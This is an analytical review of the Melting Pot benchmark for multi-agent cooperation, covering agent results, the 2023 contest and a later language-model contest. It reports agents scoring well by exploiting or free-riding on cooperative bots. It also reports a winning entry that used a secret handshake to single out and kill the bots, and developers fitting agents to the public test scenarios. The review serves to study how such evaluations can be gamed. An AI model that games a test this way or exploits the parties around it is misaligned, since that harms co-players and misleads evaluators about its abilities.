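In *Clean Up*, only the prosocial agents learned to play significantly better than at random. The selfish agents scored zero in self-play with all three algorithms because nobody cleaned the river and no apples grew, so they presumably had little chance to learn how to harvest either. When three selfish V-MPO agents joined four bots that did the cleaning, they earned 280.5 each, while the exploiters earned 722.6. Prosocial V-MPO agents earned 354.5 in the same scenario, so they did better than the selfish ones even when other players did the cleaning.

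In *Commons Harvest: Open*, the value of restraint depends on the other players. The selfish agents earned about 16 points each whoever they played with, presumably because they stripped the map of apples early and then had nothing left to eat. Sixteen agents moving at random earned 30.0 each, nearly twice as much, because they were too inefficient to wipe out the apples.

Prosocial agents limited their harvesting, and among themselves they earned three to four times as much as selfish agents. With two bots that harvest unsustainably, most of this gain disappeared, although prosocial agents of all three types still earned more than selfish ones. With six such bots, they earned less. The bots took most of the apples that the prosocial agents left to regrow, and they are also quick to knock other players out of the game. The designers intended agents to use the beam on any bot that comes too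 close to a patch, but the prosocial agents evidently did not do this well enough.

Neither selfish nor prosocial training produces agents that do well in every scenario. Leibo and colleagues conclude that a successful agent would have to be selfish or prosocial depending on the situation. Their agents had no incentive to learn this, because each trained only with agents of its own kind.

### Specialists in *Metabolic Cycles*

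Selfish agents can also depend too much on their training partners. In *Metabolic Cycles*, players carry molecules to keep two food-producing reaction cycles going. Both cycles need energy, and making more energy requires by-products from both.

OPRE performed best in this game. It scored 237.9 in self-play and still scored between 138.6 and 177.6 in the four scenarios with bots. When copies of a single agent filled every slot, the return fell to 1.5. Leibo and colleagues infer that some agents had specialized and relied on others to do the rest of the work.

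The Melting Pot paper singles out OPRE, but the other two algorithms failed in the same way. V-MPO fell from 185.6 to 6.9 and A3C from 82.3 to 0.5. In *Branched Chain Reaction*, another game about dividing up work, players must alternate between two reactions, and V-MPO fell only from 177.6 to 138.0.

### What newer algorithms score

Newer algorithms beat older ones on the held-out scenarios, but it is hard to say by how much, because researchers pick different games and scenarios and usually rescale scores relative to the other algorithms in their own comparison. Some use Melting Pot only as a collection of training games. *CoDreamer* (2024), for example, explicitly leaves out the test scenarios. *Metric-Gradient Projection for Stable Multi-Agent Policy Learning* (2026) reports a normalized return of 100% for its best method in *Clean Up* and two other games, but the agents seem to have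 been trained and scored on the same games, so the figure doesn't measure how well they play with unfamiliar co-players.

*Bidirectional Distillation* (Feng, Lin and colleagues, 2025) used held-out scenarios. In its method, some of the agents in each training episode stand in for strangers. These agents alternately learn to imitate the group's past behavior and to depart from it. For example, a group that has settled on playing dove in *Chicken* should also get practice against players who prefer hawk. Compared with five other algorithms, the method had the highest return in 22 of 25 scenarios from five games.

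OPRE was among those five, and its results were erratic. It came first in two *Coins* scenarios and last in one *Prisoner's Dilemma* scenario. But the scores are scaled so that the worst of the six algorithms gets 0 and the best gets 1, with no exploiter for comparison. None of the 2022 agents learned to cooperate in *Coins*, so even a score of 1 there could be a poor result.

*Generalizable Agent Modeling for Agent Collaboration-Competition Adaptation with Multi-Retrieval and Dynamic Generation* (Wang, Jin and colleagues, 2025) reports raw returns for one held-out scenario in each of six games. Its agent trains with a varied pool of partners. During play, the agent looks up similar situations in its memory and uses them to adjust part of its network. Over four runs it averaged 233 in *Clean Up*, against 152 for the next best method, which trains agents with a ranked library of earlier policies.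 In *Stag Hunt* the lead was only 14.6 to 13.7, well within the variation between runs. These returns shouldn't be compared with those from 2021, because the training was different and returns depend heavily on the scenario. For example, prosocial V-MPO agents earned 28.4 in one *Clean Up* scenario and 354.5 in another.

Two other studies give agents an explicit model of their partner. In *Partially Observable Zero-shot coordination by Predicting Intention of Partner*, Yang, Jeong and colleagues (2026) train an agent to estimate where an unseen partner is and what it will do next. Their agent had the highest average among the methods they compared on three benchmarks, one of them a Melting Pot game. The agent in *Hypothetical Minds* (2024) uses a large language model to form hypotheses about other players' strategies, and acts on a hypothesis once its predictions have been accurate enough.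 Its developers tested it on 30 scenarios from four Melting Pot games. *Beyond the high score* (2025) makes the widest comparison of these later studies, analyzing 26 entries to a Melting Pot contest across 51 scenarios.

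## Does a high score show that agents can cooperate with strangers?

A high score does not by itself show that agents can cooperate with strangers, because the main measure counts only what the focal agents earn. They can raise it by cooperating with strangers, but also by exploiting them or, in some games, by leaving the work to them.

### When the best answer is to exploit

The appendix to the 2021 paper describes a good way to play each scenario. When one focal agent joins seven bots that always cooperate in the *Prisoner's Dilemma*, Leibo and colleagues write that "the objective of a rational focal visitor is to exploit them". In *Chicken*, a focal agent that joins seven bots playing dove should play hawk. In *Clean Up*, three focal agents that join four devoted cleaners should eat apples and let the bots clean the river.

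The *Clean Up* advice is fairly harmless because those bots rarely eat, but defecting on a cooperator in the *Prisoner's Dilemma* lowers the partner's payoff by three points per encounter. In one resident scenario of that game, six focal agents share the map with two unconditional cooperators. The focal agents do best if they identify the two strangers, defect on them and cooperate with one another. Agents that treat strangers worse than their own kind therefore score higher in this scenario than agents that cooperate with everyone.

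Other scenarios penalize the same habits. Some use bots that retaliate when a partner defects. The designers also expect that "hawk-based policies will perform exceptionally badly" in the universalization test for *Chicken*.

The *Chicken* results partly support this. As lone visitors among doves, selfish A3C agents earned 70.2 and prosocial ones 26.4. Among copies of themselves, the selfish agents earned 14.8 and the prosocial ones 21.1. But *Chicken* has five scenarios with bots and only one universalization test. Selfish A3C agents did better in all five, and their average over the whole game is also higher.

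### What happened to the bots

Leibo and colleagues also propose two secondary measures, which track the bots. One is the bots' average return. The other is how equally the bots share it:

$$Q = 1 - \frac{\sum_{i=1}^{b}\sum_{j=1}^{b}\left|r_i^+ - r_j^+\right|}{2b\sum_{i=1}^{b} r_i^+}$$

Here *b* is the number of bots and $r_i^+$ is the return of bot *i*, with negative returns counted as zero. The fraction is the Gini coefficient, a standard measure of income inequality. Three bots that earn 30, 28 and 32 have an equality of 0.97. If one of them earned all 90 points, equality would be 0.33. The paper gives the value in that extreme case as 0, but the formula gives 1/*b*, so equality is safest to compare between scenarios with the same number of bots.

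The researchers left out purely competitive games, where any gain for the focal agents is a loss for the bots, and resident scenarios, which have few bots to measure. In the remaining scenarios, bots earned more on average alongside prosocial agents than alongside selfish ones. The exceptions were the *Chemistry* and *Collaborative Cooking* games, where the prosocial agents had never learned to do the work and so made poor partners.

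Prosocial agents usually did not make the bots' returns less equal either. In *Chicken*, they raised the bots' average return a great deal but increased inequality a little. Leibo and colleagues think inequality rose because only some of the bots found a prosocial agent to exploit.

Prosocial agents scored lower overall than selfish ones on the main measure, but the unfamiliar bots they played with did better. Choosing agents by that measure alone would therefore tend to favor those that left the bots worse off. The analysis excludes resident scenarios, so it doesn't show how a majority of focal agents affects a few outsiders.

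### When the bots do the work

*Collaborative Cooking: Impassable* shows a different problem. A counter that nobody can cross divides the kitchen, so no player can finish a dish alone. None of the trained agents learned to cook, and all scored 0.0 in self-play. The table shows their scores with bots that can cook.

| Agent | Self-play | One agent visits three bots | Three agents host one bot |
|---|---|---|---|
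| A3C | 0.0 | 211.7 | 0.2 |
| OPRE | 0.0 | 193.0 | 0.2 |
| V-MPO | 0.0 | 125.0 | 0.0 |
| Random | 0.0 | 198.6 | 0.0 |
| Exploiter | – | 268.9 | 34.0 |

An agent that pressed buttons at random earned 198.6 as a visitor, evidently because the three bots cooked and the visitor shared the reward. On a scale where the worst agent (V-MPO) scores 0 and the best (the exploiter) scores 1, the random agent's performance score was 0.51. In the *Passable* version, where one player can do every task, a single bot could earn the reward for everyone, and three random agents who hosted it earned 108.8 each.

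Agapiou and colleagues found something similar in 2022, when the random agent beat every other agent in one *Collaborative Cooking* scenario. They attribute this to the random agent "staying out of the way" of competent bots, while the trained agents interfered with them. This would also explain why V-MPO did so much worse than random play in 2021.

To judge whether a high score reflects cooperation, readers can compare each return with the random agent's and check whether the agents can also do the job without the bots. A single average over scenarios doesn't provide this information.

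### The 2023 contest

*Melting Pot Contest* (Trivedi, Khan and colleagues, 2024) reports on a public competition that drew more than 600 participants. The organizers wanted to promote "cooperative intelligence", which they define as an agent's ability to "achieve its goals in ways that also promote social welfare" with a wide range of partners. But they ranked the entries by focal per-capita return. They tried to close the gap between this score and their goal by choosing scenarios in which an agent can serve both itself and the group, though it doesn't have to.

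The contest used four substrates: *Clean Up*, the eight-player *Prisoner's Dilemma*, *Territory: Rooms* and *Allelopathic Harvest*. In *Allelopathic Harvest*, sixteen players plant and eat berries of three colors. Berries ripen faster when most of them are the same color, but players differ in which color gives them the most reward.

Teams could use 22 public scenarios however they wished. These still included visits to unconditional cooperators and to altruistic cleaners, and none was a universalization test. The organizers kept another 51 hidden. For ten days, teams could see their scores on 12 of the 51 and adjust their agents, so almost a quarter of the final test was not entirely new to them. Each finalist then played 80 episodes of each of the 51 scenarios.

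Of the 23 teams in the final, eight beat the best baseline from the 2022 report. Several of the strong entries used reinforcement learning, which the organizers count as real progress. The winner instead used rules that its developers wrote by hand for each game and repeatedly refined after watching how they performed.

The *Appendix for the Melting Pot Contest 2023 Report* lists these rules. In *Clean Up*, the focal agents first line up along the west wall. At step 35, the two closest to the water become cleaners. A cleaner leaves for the orchard if it has seen no dirt for 20 steps or has recently seen enough other players in the water, and it returns when it runs out of apples. This is a sensible, flexible division of labor, but in one scenario the focal agents used it to get a reciprocating bot to clean and then left to eat.

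In *Territory: Rooms*, the focal agents follow rules that are hostile to strangers. Each focal agent begins with a fixed sequence of turns and shots of the beam that claims territory. If a neighbor doesn't perform the same sequence, the agent treats it as a bot. Focal agents that meet later fire the beam as a greeting. Focal agents also hunt the bots and take their territory. Trivedi and colleagues describe an episode in which two focal agents killed the only bot and then divided up the territory peacefully.

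Drawing focal players independently doesn't prevent this, because a secret handshake works whichever players are drawn. The organizers say they had assumed that learning agents wouldn't exploit the difference between focal agents and bots, and had not allowed for hand-written agents. Another leading team, which combined learning with hand-written strategies, also looked for ways to tell the two groups apart. In *Allelopathic Harvest*, it wanted its agents to turn blue so they could recognize each other, but it had mixed up the codes for red and blue.

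High focal returns often went with poor returns for the bots, especially among hand-written entries. The top two teams owed their places to a few games and did very badly in others. In the *Prisoner's Dilemma*, the winner's agents collected defect items whenever they could see any, and in an analysis of eight entries, the winner's was the weakest in that game. The game's scenarios penalized indiscriminate defection, but the winner's good results in other games made up for it in the average.

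Trivedi and colleagues conclude that they should have ranked teams game by game, designed more varied scenarios and used several measures of social welfare.

### Which abilities did the contest reward?

In *Beyond the high score*, Marko Tešić and four co-authors, two of them contest organizers, try to infer from the contest results what the entries were good at. They started with 16 yes-or-no labels the organizers had attached to the hidden scenarios, such as whether a scenario demands reciprocity or forgiveness. They dropped duplicate labels and those not associated with lower scores, since a real demand should make a scenario harder. Seven labels remained: being a visitor, reciprocity, forgiveness, following conventions, teaching, coping with time pressure and treating newcomers well.

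For each entry, the researchers then fitted a statistical model of its expected score, on a scale from 0 to 1:

$$\Lambda = \prod_{j=1}^{7}\left[(1-\delta_j)\,\rho + \delta_j\,\theta_j\right]$$

Here $\delta_j$ is 1 if the scenario has label *j* and 0 if it doesn't, $\theta_j$ is the entry's ability on that label, and $\rho$ is the entry's "base chance", which applies for each label the scenario lacks. Because the seven terms are multiplied, strength in one ability cannot make up for weakness in another.

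The winner's best entry had a base chance of 0.837, a visitor ability of 0.974 and a reciprocity ability of only 0.416. Under the model, its expected score is therefore 0.837⁷, or about 0.29, in a scenario with no labels. The expected score rises to 0.33 if the only label is "visitor" and falls to 0.14 if the only label is "reciprocity".

Higher-scoring entries had higher base chances, meaning they did especially well in scenarios that demanded none of the seven abilities. Some lower-scoring entries were better at reciprocity and at following conventions. Tešić and colleagues think it plausible that the top entries, including some that used learning, gained much of their lead in scenarios where cooperation brought no advantage.

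That fits what is known about the winner, but the statistical evidence is weaker than it looks. Some labels apply to only a handful of scenarios. The labels "partner choice", "time pressure" and "ostracism" mark exactly the same scenarios, so it is impossible to tell their effects apart. For several entries, the labels predicted scores poorly. The model also doesn't account for which game a scenario belongs to, so an apparent weakness in reciprocity might be a weakness in one game.

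Two further problems seem likely, although the paper does not mention them. When labels are sparse, the base chance has to account for much of an entry's total score, so the base chance and the total score would tend to rise together regardless of what the agents did. The model also infers abilities from focal returns, so an agent that earns a lot by exploiting its hosts would get a high rating as a visitor.

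### How unfamiliar are the strangers?

Focal agents have never met the bots, but they may have trained with agents much like them. Leibo and colleagues write that for a population to do well, "self-play should have adequately explored similar behavior" to that of the bots. The test therefore partly measures whether training covered the right kinds of behavior, and an agent can pass without being able to figure out a partner unlike any it has trained with.

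Many of the 2021 bots were also trained with the same algorithms as the agents under test. In one *King of the Hill* scenario, V-MPO agents faced bots that had trained with V-MPO on the game's ordinary reward. The V-MPO agents scored −3.2, while A3C agents scored −969.5 against the same bots. Two evenly matched teams would be expected to score near zero, so this scenario was probably close to more self-play for V-MPO. But V-MPO also beat a team of A3C bots trained on a different reward, so familiarity cannot explain all of its success.

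Because the scenarios are public, developers can also fit an agent to the bots without training on them, for example by trying ten versions and keeping the one with the best test score. The contest's hidden scenarios only partly solved this problem, because they came from the same distribution as the public ones, and the organizers suspect that the two sets were too similar. Success on the hidden set shows that an entry could handle new variations on known types of bot, but how it would do with types its developers had never thought of, or with people, is still an open question.

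Some studies report Melting Pot results without testing agents with strangers. *CoDreamer* skips the test scenarios, lets its agents communicate, and gives each of them the sum of everyone's rewards. This is a reasonable way to study teamwork, its stated aim, but the shared reward removes the conflict of interest. A high score in this setup therefore doesn't show that agents can cope with strangers or resist the temptation to free ride.

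### The same idea with language models

Smith and colleagues describe a 2024 contest for language-model agents. The agents act by writing text in Concordia, a simulation in which a "game master" program determines what happens next. Tasks in the five substrates include haggling over fruit, deciding whether to join a strike and negotiating an alliance between two villages. Resident and visitor modes work much as before.

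Several changes address weaknesses of the earlier contest. The protocol scores an agent by the share of players who cooperate with one another, so an agent should not gain by exploiting a cooperator. In most scenarios, an agent can do well only by finding mutual gains, though the organizers added some uncooperative co-players to see whether agents would adapt. They rescaled scores between the lowest and highest values possible in theory, which avoids the problem with weak exploiters. They also labeled the scenarios before the contest began. In the last round, the leading entries played with one another, so some of the strangers came from rival teams.

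All 25 teams had to use the same language model, Gemma 2 with 9 billion parameters, and could change only the code around it. Their agents averaged 0.426 out of 1, and only five were clearly better than the baseline, a simple "rational agent". Scenarios that called for persuasion, negotiation, coordination, following conventions or discouraging antisocial behavior each lowered the expected score by 10 to 20 percentage points.

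Gemma 2 is a small model from 2024 that sometimes failed to produce relevant text, so these scores are weak evidence of what the strongest current models can do. Overfitting also remained a problem, as several participants reported that their agents had done markedly better on the public scenarios than on the 14 hidden ones.
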